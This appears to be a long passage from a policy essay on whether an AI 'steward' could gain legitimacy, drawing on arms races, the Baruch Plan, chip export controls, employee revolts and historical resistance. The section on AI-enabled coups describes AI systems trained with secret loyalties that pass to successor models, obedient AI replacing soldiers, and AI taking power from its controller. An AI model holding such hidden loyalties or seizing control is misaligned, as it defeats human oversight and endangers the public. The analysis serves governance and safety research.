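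*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If both states are afraid enough of losing control of AI, both pause without needing to trust each other. If neither is afraid enough, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, a joint pause may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to catch up. Pausing becomes easier when winning would bring a smaller advantage over the loser, and when states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

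Neither model includes a state's opinion of whether its rival has the right to build superintelligence. Such opinions may still matter, but the models show that fear alone is enough to explain both racing and restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that a secret and hurried project, with no public input, would undermine America's authority to build superintelligence on the world's behalf, but their case for expecting an attack doesn't rely on this.

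Mazarr wants the United States and China to replace threats with a promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to watch each other's progress closely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, so neither side would face a single moment when it must attack or submit. He also thinks each should keep investing so it doesn't fall far behind, and protect its society against AI-assisted terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents.

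Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for such promises to be enough by themselves. His plan is also much less convincing if progress is sudden, as Hendrycks and Khoja think it could be once AI systems do all the research. Parts of it may also conflict. He suggests hiding and dispersing some equipment to protect American AI from attack, but that would make it harder for China to check what the equipment was doing. Mueller similarly argues that a state can't both protect itself as well as possible and reassure its rival by staying vulnerable.

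### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical test came in June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. Inspectors would enter every country, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

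Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and would discuss enforcement separately. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while America still had the bomb. Under the Soviet plan, America would have disarmed with no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs.

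The American plan did well by the usual procedural standards. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for it, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote didn't persuade Moscow, which expected America's friends to outvote it in any international body. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so a fairer proposal might have made no difference. The Soviet Union used spies to speed up its work and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

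Even a close ally stopped relying on American promises. In 1944, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that their countries would continue to work together on nuclear energy after the war. In 1946, Congress passed a law that ended most of this cooperation, and the following January the British government decided to build its own bomb. Britain had no reason to fear an American attack, but it wanted the influence and security a bomb would bring, and it had just seen how easily a new government and legislature could drop a predecessor's commitment.

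The same history is evidence against the view that preventive attack is almost inevitable. For four years, the United States could have struck the Soviet programme without facing nuclear retaliation. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher famous for opposing war, suggested threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control. The United States did not attack. Its leaders had few bombs at first, did not want another world war, and had poor intelligence. In 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet test would most likely take place in mid-1953.

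### China and the chip controls

American export controls on AI chips are a more recent case, in which the restraint was imposed. In October 2022, the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. China had no say in the decision and publicly rejected it. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve American technological dominance, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

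China also retaliated in December 2024. A day after Washington tightened the controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. Meanwhile it spent heavily on making its own chips, including through a state fund of about $47 billion set up in 2024. It had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips for years before the controls, so they can't explain all of this spending, but they made the case for it much stronger.

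Others evaded the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The smugglers probably cared more about profit than about America's right to make the rule. Their customers wanted the chips for AI, and might have wanted them just as much if an international body had imposed the ban.

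Export controls on advanced chips have constrained Chinese AI developers despite smuggling. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China might have obtained far more chips without the controls, so smuggling doesn't show that they failed.

Later events look like a commitment problem. The United States allowed Nvidia to sell China a weaker chip, the H20, then blocked it in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. By September, Chinese regulators had reportedly told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for their market. In December, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. These reversals give China good reason to keep building its own chips, even when better American ones are available.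 A steward that offered China access to its AI could meet the same response.

China has nevertheless responded more mildly than theories of sabotage might suggest. There is no public evidence that it has attacked American data centres to slow AI development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let Americans get there first, then copy what they learn and put it to better use. If so, China would want American laboratories to keep running so that it could spy on them.

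This is good evidence that a state can reject an imposed rule without sabotaging the country that imposed it. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Chinese leaders may not have believed anyone was close to building it. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of winning the race could provoke the competition it describes.

### Secret projects under a pause

An enforced pause creates its own commitment problem. A state that stops must trust the enforcers to stop too, and not to resume once it has fallen behind. If it doesn't trust them, it can reduce its risk by continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary pause would fail for this reason, and because militaries want the dangerous capabilities it would forbid.

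Agreement alone doesn't prevent cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and helped to oversee it, but soon expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, a belief they could use to excuse their own work.

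Force can also drive a project into secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb, since Iraq still had none when the Gulf War began ten years later, but foreign governments knew much less about what Iraq was doing. An airstrike on a forbidden data centre could have the same result.

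A pause is therefore likely to depend more on verification than on whether every government thinks the rule is fair. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. With current methods, building superintelligence would take huge data centres that satellites can see. Governments could combine satellite images with auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips themselves. Checks wouldn't have to be perfect, because a state that would rather hold back needs only enough confidence that its rivals are holding back too.

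Secret projects must avoid discovery for as long as they last, so even weak monitoring can be effective. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding a project each month, they would find 93 per cent of projects that took a year. But if better methods let a secret team finish in three months, they would catch only 49 per cent. (This treats each month's chance as independent, which is generous to the inspectors, since a project that is well hidden in January is probably still well hidden in June.)

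Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about controlling AI in general. They put it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look alike and both sectors depend on the technology. Inspectors who looked closely enough to detect cheating would also learn military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman reply in effect that superintelligence is an exception, since it needs unusually large facilities and no economy relies on it yet. That is plausible for the largest training runs, but companies use the same data centres to build and run commercial AI, so an inspector would have to judge what the computers were doing as well as count them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the code and report only whether the site was complying.

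Smuggling makes the task harder, because a pause would start with an unknown number of chips already unaccounted for. The middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in one year, more than the 100,000 in the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI switched on in 2024, which was then among the largest in the world. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, however. To run a secret cluster of that size, a state would have had to gather them in one place and hide the electricity supply.

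Legitimacy could help in the countries that smugglers pass through. A customs officer in Singapore or Malaysia has little reason to inspect every crate for the sake of American dominance. She might look more carefully if her own government had helped write the rule and believed the danger was real.

### What a steward could offer other states

One remedy for the commitment problem is to hand over part of the advantage before it grows. Fearon notes that in European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let other states gain too, which gave them less reason to attack. With AI, the equivalent might be chips, access to the most capable systems or a share of the profits. But a rival could use chips or a copy of the AI to build a competing project, so a steward worried about safety would probably prefer to share the benefits and keep the technology.

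Researchers at Forethought, a British organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have proposed that a coalition led by the United States build advanced AI, share the benefits with countries outside the coalition, and guarantee that it would respect their sovereignty. One model is Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States led it, but other countries invested in it, had votes and gained from the service.

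The proposal addresses the fear of losing wealth and independence, and a country without that fear has less reason to attack. It also gives governments outside the coalition something to lose if they support a saboteur. But the coalition would be guaranteeing limits on its own power, and if a decisive lead really freed it from needing anyone's consent, nobody could make it keep those guarantees. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 joined its allies in founding a rival, Intersputnik, even though a satellite network threatened nobody's survival.

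In the worked example, a more generous promise reduced the trust needed from 43 per cent to 38, while an equal improvement in what the rival would keep if betrayed reduced it to 33. The coalition's guarantees would therefore be worth more if they included things it couldn't easily take back. It could pay some of the benefits in advance, let foreign inspectors into its data centres from the start, and avoid building defences against other countries' nuclear missiles.

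In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a different way to give outsiders a stake. Private companies would develop AGI under their host government's supervision, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. He argues that this is more practical than creating a new international body because it relies on existing companies, stock markets and property law. A Chinese state fund that owned part of an American AI company would lose money if China sabotaged the company.

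Ownership in this scheme depends on wealth. The Azerbaijani village girl in Bostrom's earlier paper would be exposed to the risk but would probably own no stock, unless her government bought some for her. Small shareholders also have little influence over a company and none over its host government, which could take control of the technology in an emergency. Dividends would therefore do little to reassure a state that feared subjugation.

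Foreign shares are also easy to seize. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. They had strong reasons, but Beijing will have noticed that a rival can lose its foreign assets just when relations break down. Shares would do more to reassure countries like Brazil or India, which have less reason to expect that kind of breakdown and might otherwise have no part in the project.

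## Would the people who carry out the transition cooperate, and could AI replace them?

A steward that reassured its rivals and outlasted public anger could still fail if its own people stopped working for it. Subjects may submit because they are helpless, but Weber observed that a ruler normally also needs a staff he can count on to carry out his orders. Even a ruler who can ignore what his subjects think must give his officials and guards some reason to obey him, and Weber thought that pay alone made their obedience relatively unstable.

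Under what Weber called legal authority, modern officials have a reason to refuse orders that exceed the limits of their superior's office. But they don't own the weapons, files or buildings they work with, so an employer can replace anyone who refuses. AI engineers don't own the data centres either, but much of what makes them useful is their knowledge, which they can take to a competitor.

### When soldiers refuse orders

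Soldiers sometimes disobey orders despite the risk of prison or worse, and their disobedience can decide whether a government survives. In Chenoweth and Stephan's data, major defections by the security forces made an uprising 60 per cent more likely to succeed.

Rulers organise their armies to keep them loyal. *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal, 2023) describes three methods. A ruler can fill the army with his own ethnic or religious group, as in Syria and Bahrain, and such armies usually defend him against protesters from other groups. He can build up rival forces, but the neglected army may abandon him, as Tunisia's did. Or he can buy the army's loyalty with money and political influence, as in Egypt. Most of those benefits go to senior officers, so the lower ranks may side with the public. Egypt's army held back from repressing protesters in 2011 but repressed them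 in 2013.

Croissant's *Mass Protests and the Military* reports that in forty crises between 1946 and 2014, the type of regime and the army's record of human rights violations largely explained whether the army used force. Officers who have already committed crimes presumably fear what a new government would do to them.

Algeria's rulers relied on money and influence, and its army has used violence against some opposition movements but not others. It killed hundreds of people during protests in 1988, and its coup in 1992 led to a civil war in which more than 200,000 people died. But when huge crowds protested in February 2019 against a fifth term for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the army forced him to resign within six weeks. The protests continued for almost another year, and soldiers never fired on the protesters.

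Grewal surveyed Algerian soldiers while this was happening. He couldn't safely send interviewers, so he advertised an academic survey on Facebook. Of the 18,744 people who completed it, 3,993 said they had served in the military. He removed those who didn't know that a sergeant outranks a corporal and those whose answers were incomplete or inconsistent. That left 2,235, about a third of whom were on active duty.

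Grewal asked what the military would do if ordered to repress the protesters. About 73.5 per cent of respondents expected it to refuse, and 10.5 per cent expected it to agree. Grewal thinks the main reasons were that the protesters were peaceful and friendly to soldiers, and that the military had come to regret the 1990s. About 45 per cent of respondents opposed the 1992 coup, and 12 per cent supported it.

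Before asking the question, Grewal reminded randomly chosen respondents of one fact about the protests. Expectations of repression rose among those who read either that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces or that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, supported the regime.

None of this directly measures whether soldiers thought Bouteflika had a right to rule. They seem to have cared more about whom they would be shooting, how repression had gone last time and what they stood to lose. The survey can't show that soldiers would have disobeyed, because the sample wasn't representative and nobody ordered them to shoot. But generals who expect a refusal have good reason not to give an order, so soldiers' attitudes can restrain a government without a mutiny. The restraint was limited, since the police still arrested hundreds of protesters and the regime pressed on with its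 own plans for elections and a new constitution.

A threat to an AI company may affect its employees in the same way that a threat to the military's power affects the military. Employees who own shares would lose money if critics succeeded in closing the company, so a campaign to abolish it could make them more loyal to the company.

Beliefs about who had the right to give orders played a clearer part in South Korea. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission. The Korea Times (2024) reports that soldiers at the commission thought their orders were illegal and stalled, for instance by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. After the Assembly voted to lift martial law, the troops left the commission without its servers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law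 Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* reports that civilians also resisted, some by standing in front of armoured vehicles.

Fear of prosecution could have produced the same behaviour. South Korea had imprisoned two former presidents over an earlier coup, so a soldier who obeyed Yoon might have ended up in court if Yoon lost. Won (2025) notes in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* that trials for insurrection have since begun. But the soldiers could fear prosecution only because they doubted that Yoon was entitled to give the order, or that he would get away with it.

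Quiet evasion of this kind is common. An essay from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes how armies resist orders to use force by staying in their barracks or avoiding direct clashes with civilians. AI researchers could similarly work slowly or ask for one more safety test, and a manager would struggle to tell this from ordinary caution.

### What staff at AI companies have done

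In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

The protest changed what Google did but had less effect on the Pentagon. Palantir and other contractors took over the work, and the programme grew. Google's concession didn't last. In 2024, the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

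OpenAI's employees had far more influence in November 2023. The company's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned less than a week later, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

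The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right was of little use once nearly all of OpenAI's employees refused to work for it. The episode strongly supports Weber's view of staff, though we can't tell how much of the revolt came from a belief that the board had acted wrongly. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the sale at risk. The episode also gives a reason to doubt that employees would restrain a reckless steward, because here they overruled the board that was supposed to supervise Altman.

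In February 2026, the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's leaders refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, a decision Anthropic challenged in court.

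Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same restrictions. OpenAI nevertheless announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. After criticism from employees and customers, it added wording against domestic surveillance. The head of its robotics hardware team still resigned over the deal.

In both military disputes, the government could turn to another supplier. Employees would have more power over a project with no competitors, as long as it still needed them. A coalition that reserved all advanced development for itself might therefore depend on its staff more than any single company does today.

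Staff might also object to releasing a model they think is too dangerous, whoever the customer is. They wouldn't necessarily revolt, because someone can think a model is dangerous and still accept her employer's right to decide what to do with it. She may also stay because she expects her replacement to be less careful. Even so, releasing such a model would probably test employees' loyalty much more than an ordinary product launch.

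### Refusing, leaving, telling and sabotaging

Employees who object have several options, and they affect a project in different ways.

| What the employee does | Example | What it changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses to do some of the work | Google, 2018 | Google left Project Maven, and other firms took over |
| Resigns | A group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021 | OpenAI gained a strong competitor |
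| Reports a problem to the authorities (whistleblowing) | Insiders complained to the US financial regulator in 2024 about OpenAI's secrecy agreements | Senators asked OpenAI to explain itself |
| Gives information to the press or public (leaking) | Documents reached the press in 2024 showing that OpenAI could cancel the shares of former staff who criticised it | OpenAI dropped the threat within days |
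| Damages the work (sabotage) | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of a model | ByteDance sued him for about $1.1 million |

Someone who refuses, resigns or informs others leaves the final decision to managers, officials or the public, whereas a saboteur makes it alone and usually in secret. The ByteDance case is evidence that one junior insider can disrupt a project, but it reportedly grew out of a quarrel over computing resources and had nothing to do with legitimacy. A leak can do more damage than sabotage if it gives a rival the finished model.

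Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, the terrorism scholar, describes two kinds of insider who might turn to violence or sabotage. One is a worker who has lost income or status to automation and knows the building's weak points. As a partial precedent, he cites a fire at a California warehouse in April 2026 that caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Prosecutors say an employee started it while filming himself complaining about his pay, though he didn't mention AI.

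The other is an AI researcher who believes she has helped build something catastrophic. Veilleux-Lepage compares her with Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked American government secrets after losing faith in official channels. Snowden and Manning wanted the public to know about something that was already happening, whereas the researcher expects an irreversible disaster. She may think publicity would come too late to prevent it, which would give her more reason to disrupt the project herself.

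Veilleux-Lepage knows of no AI researcher who has committed or planned political violence. A fairly simple explanation is that researchers have better options. They can find well-paid work elsewhere, and journalists and legislators listen to them. OpenAI's reversal over former employees' shares shows that publicity can work quickly. A steward that silenced its staff and shut down its competitors would remove many of these options.

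### Could a steward do without people?

If AI could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and engineers, a steward might not need anyone's willing cooperation. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a stable transition requires legitimacy, and *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets it out in detail. The paper starts from the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize or hold a country alone, because other people have to fight, collect taxes and keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt can fail. Sufficiently capable AI would remove the need for these people.

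They identify three ways this could happen. In the most open one, a head of state or company chief replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. An AI system built to obey would fire on a crowd when ordered to, where a human soldier might hesitate.

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone inside an AI company might train a system to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. If that system then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might eventually buy AI that was already loyal to him.

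Finally, a few people in the leading project might have sole use of its most powerful AI. They could have it do the work of a huge number of experts in strategy, hacking or weapons design before anyone outside the project knew it existed.

Plotters might seize power by taking over the army's existing AI systems or by building a new force of drones and robots. An elected leader might instead dismantle the courts and other checks on his power, using AI to replace officials who objected.

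A rough calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Keeping all 100 people but making each half as likely to talk would raise it only to 37 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but soldiers watch one another and so tend to obey or refuse together. A plot's real chances could therefore be better or worse.

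Davidson and his colleagues propose several safeguards. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems. Anthropic already asks its Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But whoever controls the training could make a version without that rule, so the safeguard still depends on someone noticing and objecting.

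One reader of the report pointed out that a person who uses AI to take power has to trust it to hand that power over. He can't easily rely on humans to control the AI if his purpose is to do without them. The steward would then depend on the AI much as Weber's ruler depended on his staff. The objection therefore holds only if developers can make very capable AI reliably obedient. If they can't, a steward that replaced people with AI would no longer need human consent, but its own systems could take power from it.

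### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can already help control a population comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition software. Local police bought more of this software in the quarter after a rise in unrest.

That makes it hard to tell whether the software worked, because the places with the most software were also the most restless, and a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues solved this problem by using the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether a protest also breaks out in a particular area. The police can't control the weather, so the researchers could test whether the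 same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. For example, if the weather would otherwise have produced 20 extra incidents, it would produce about 15. Where the authorities had also bought high-resolution cameras, an increase of one standard deviation in both cut the effect by at least half. Cameras without AI did not reduce the effect.

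Beraja and colleagues also checked whether places that bought AI were simply better governed. AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. There is some uncertainty about the main result, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level in the simplest version of the test but met the usual 5 per cent standard after the researchers controlled for population.

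Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small version of what Davidson and his colleagues predict. But the Chinese authorities still needed people to install the system, watch the screens and make arrests. Facial recognition helped willing officials control the public, but it fell far short of replacing those officials. It also contained only part of the unrest, though the software was primitive compared with today's AI.

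### What a steward would still need

AI may eventually make consent unnecessary, but until then a steward needs researchers to improve the AI, companies to supply electricity and chips, and officials to grant permits. OpenAI's employees brought down its board in less than a week, and a steward that provoked a similar revolt could lose its lead before using it.

This reply depends on progress being slow enough for people to see what is coming while they are still needed. It is much weaker if AI takes over research within a few months inside one secretive company, because by the time employees understand what their work was for, the company might be able to continue without them. The reply is stronger if progress is spread among several companies, since people who leave one can strengthen another, though each company can then more easily get work done elsewhere.

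Other states could still pressure a steward that no longer needed its own citizens. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests they could threaten war, or withhold essential parts for making chips, unless the leading country gave them access to its AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. A private company is in a weaker position than a government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over.

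How effective this pressure is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the leading project can do without outsiders. If better software is enough to pull far ahead, a project could do so with the chips it already has, and a boycott would take effect too late. If it needs new factories, it will need foreign suppliers for years. Forethought also notes that a coalition controlling the whole chip supply chain would be less exposed to this pressure. Such a coalition would need its members' consent at the start, but could become the steward that is hardest for anyone else to restrain.

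People might also resist earlier because they expect to lose their influence later. Their position resembles a declining state's in Fearon's theory of war. A worker who can strike this year but expects AI to have replaced her in three years has no reason to trust the steward's promise to look after her then. She may do better to demand guarantees now, such as a share in the company or a legal limit on what its AI can do. The same reasoning applies to soldiers and civil servants, and to voters whose taxes and labour a government currently needs.

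For people to resist together, progress has to be fast enough to frighten them but gradual enough for them to organise. They also need to know who is gaining the power they are losing, which is easier when a few companies lead than when thousands of employers each automate a little. But people who fear losing their jobs to AI may keep quiet to keep them, especially if they have seen others dismissed for protesting. Each would rather someone else took the risk, and by the time enough of them are ready to act together, AI may be doing so much of their work that refusing to do the rest has little effect.

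A steward enforcing a pause would depend on people for longer, because it would be forbidding the kind of AI most capable of replacing inspectors, customs officers and police. The steward could use existing systems to study satellite images or search records, but it would still need officials in many countries to enter buildings and seize equipment. It could escape this dependence by secretly building the forbidden AI, but it would need engineers willing to break the rule that its inspectors were enforcing.

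## Does resistance make the AI transition more dangerous?

Opponents can deprive a steward of staff, time and money without making the world less safe. If the project was reckless, they may make the world safer. Nobody has measured how resistance affects the risk from AI, but researchers have estimated its effect on safety in three other cases. Parents in Pakistan refused vaccines, protesters in France destroyed speed cameras, and public pressure in Germany led the government to close nuclear power stations.

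### Pakistan's fake vaccination campaign

In early 2011, the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from the children there. The health workers he hired didn't know the real purpose. The Guardian revealed the scheme that July. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and now they could point to a vaccinator who had worked for the CIA.

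Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) estimated the effect in *In Vaccines We Trust?* using a household survey covering 18,795 young children. They compared children born before and after the story broke, in districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election and in districts where those parties had done badly. They expected parents who sympathised with the Taliban to hear and believe more of its propaganda. A child counted as vaccinated only if the interviewer could check the vaccination card.

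About 42 per cent of the children had received a first dose of polio vaccine. After the story broke, that share fell by 5.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates in the most Islamist tenth of districts fell by 23 to 39 per cent relative to the least Islamist tenth, depending on the vaccine. The drop in polio vaccination was about 3 points larger for girls, which fits the rumour about sterilisation. Districts also had about 0.8 more polio cases a year for each standard deviation of extra Islamist support, compared with an average of 0.9.

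The polio cases are weaker evidence than the vaccination rates. The case data cover only 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, and by 2014 militants had spent two years murdering vaccination workers, which may explain part of the increase in cases. The main vaccination results cover children born before that violence could have had much effect, and health workers ran about as many vaccination drives as before. Parents' refusals therefore probably explain most of the fall in vaccination. Comparing districts also misses any loss of trust that was the same everywhere.

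The Taliban seem to have used one real abuse to argue against vaccines in general, which may have added to the damage done by the news itself. Vaccination fell furthest where people relied on religious leaders and word of mouth instead of newspapers and television, although the mainstream press had covered the scheme thoroughly. Vaccination also fell less among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators had started enlisting religious leaders to vouch for the vaccines.

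### France's speed cameras

On 1 July 2018, France lowered the speed limit on two-way rural roads without a central barrier from 90 to 80 km/h. The *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") began protesting over fuel taxes on 17 November, and some smashed, burned or painted over speed cameras. By January, they had damaged 60 per cent of the country's fixed cameras, an interior ministry spokesman told CNN (2019). According to a later government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, vandals destroyed nearly a quarter of the fixed cameras between November 2018 and March 2019.

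The new limit initially cut the average speed of cars by 3.9 km/h, but speeds rose again by about 1 km/h after the vandalism began. The French road safety observatory's *Provisional 12 months evaluation of the speed limit reduction* (ONISR, 2019) gives two estimates of how many more lives the limit would otherwise have saved by the end of June 2019.

The higher estimate, 150 deaths, comes from comparing monthly deaths on rural roads with the 2013–17 average. Deaths were about 30 a month below that average in the four months before the vandalism but only 11 a month below it in the next eight, and (30 − 11) × 8 is about 150. This estimate depends heavily on October 2018, when deaths were 61 below average. Without October, the earlier figure is 19 a month below average and the estimate falls to about 60. The observatory's lower estimate, 40, is based on the change in speeds, so it depends on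 an assumption about how many deaths each extra kilometre per hour causes.

It is plausible that destroying the cameras led to some deaths, since Blais and Carnis (2015) had linked their introduction to a 19.7 per cent fall in traffic fatalities. Some people doubt that the cameras mattered at all. A member of parliament pointed out in a question published by the Assemblée nationale that the years with the fewest working cameras also had the fewest road deaths. ONISR's *Accidentalité routière 2019* (2020) records almost no change in mainland France, with 3,248 deaths in 2018 and 3,244 in 2019, but deaths on rural roads fell by 72 while deaths in towns rose by 74. The new speed limit had also come in just before the vandalism, so its benefits could have hidden the harm.

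The 80 km/h limit still worked. Cerema's *Abaissement de la vitesse maximale autorisée à 80 km/h* (2020), the official final evaluation, counts 331 fewer deaths on rural roads over 18 months than in the reference period. Support for the limit rose from 30 per cent beforehand to 48 per cent in June 2020, and the share of people completely opposed to it halved. But opponents also won a lawful concession. ONISR's *Increasing the speed limit to 90 kph on certain departmental roads* explains that local authorities have been able to restore the old 90 km/h limit on some roads since 2020. Because this change is permanent, it could eventually lead to more deaths than the vandalism did.

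### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans demonstrated against nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government, which had recently extended the lives of the country's seventeen reactors, shut eight of them and promised to close the rest by 2022.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed by 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and power stations to predict how much each plant would have generated with and without the closures. Coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the closures cost $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. They put the number of extra deaths at 1,100 a year, according to World Nuclear News'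 *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

In the version published two years later, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the figure of 1,100 deaths may be too high. It is also hard to know what Germany would have done if its reactors had kept running. If the closures led it to build wind and solar power faster, they caused fewer deaths than estimated.

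Closing reactors also reduces the chance of a nuclear accident. Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion. Closing ten reactors at a cost of €5 billion a year would be worthwhile only if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year. By 2011, the world's reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, with two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.14 per cent chance of a major accident each year.

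In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. A policy can therefore have wide public support and still be the more dangerous choice. A steward that gave in to a similar campaign against AI would become more popular, but whether anyone was safer would depend on what replaced its project.

### How resistance could make AI more dangerous

The most serious danger is probably that people will stop cooperating with safety measures, as happened in Pakistan. Monitoring AI depends on engineers who report faults, companies that admit to accidents and governments that let inspectors in. A steward that used safety inspections to spy on its rivals could lose their cooperation and that of everyone else it relies on. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government. The inspectors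 had left the previous month and did not return until November 2002. Iraq had other reasons to keep them out, but the spying gave it a good excuse.

So far there are only hints that conflict over AI is making companies and their critics share fewer early warnings. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several small non-profit groups that had criticised it. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had funded them, but some of the groups called this intimidation. Companies and critics who deal with each other through lawyers are less likely to share early warnings. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to report serious incidents. These laws make reporting less dependent on goodwill, but it is hard to force a company to look for problems it would rather not find.

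Threats could also make companies more secretive. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat and advised staff to hide their badges in public. Those measures protect people without concealing anything about the technology. It would be more worrying if companies stopped publishing frank accounts of how their models misbehave to give critics less to quote. They have an incentive to do so, but clear cases from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and companies already have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet.

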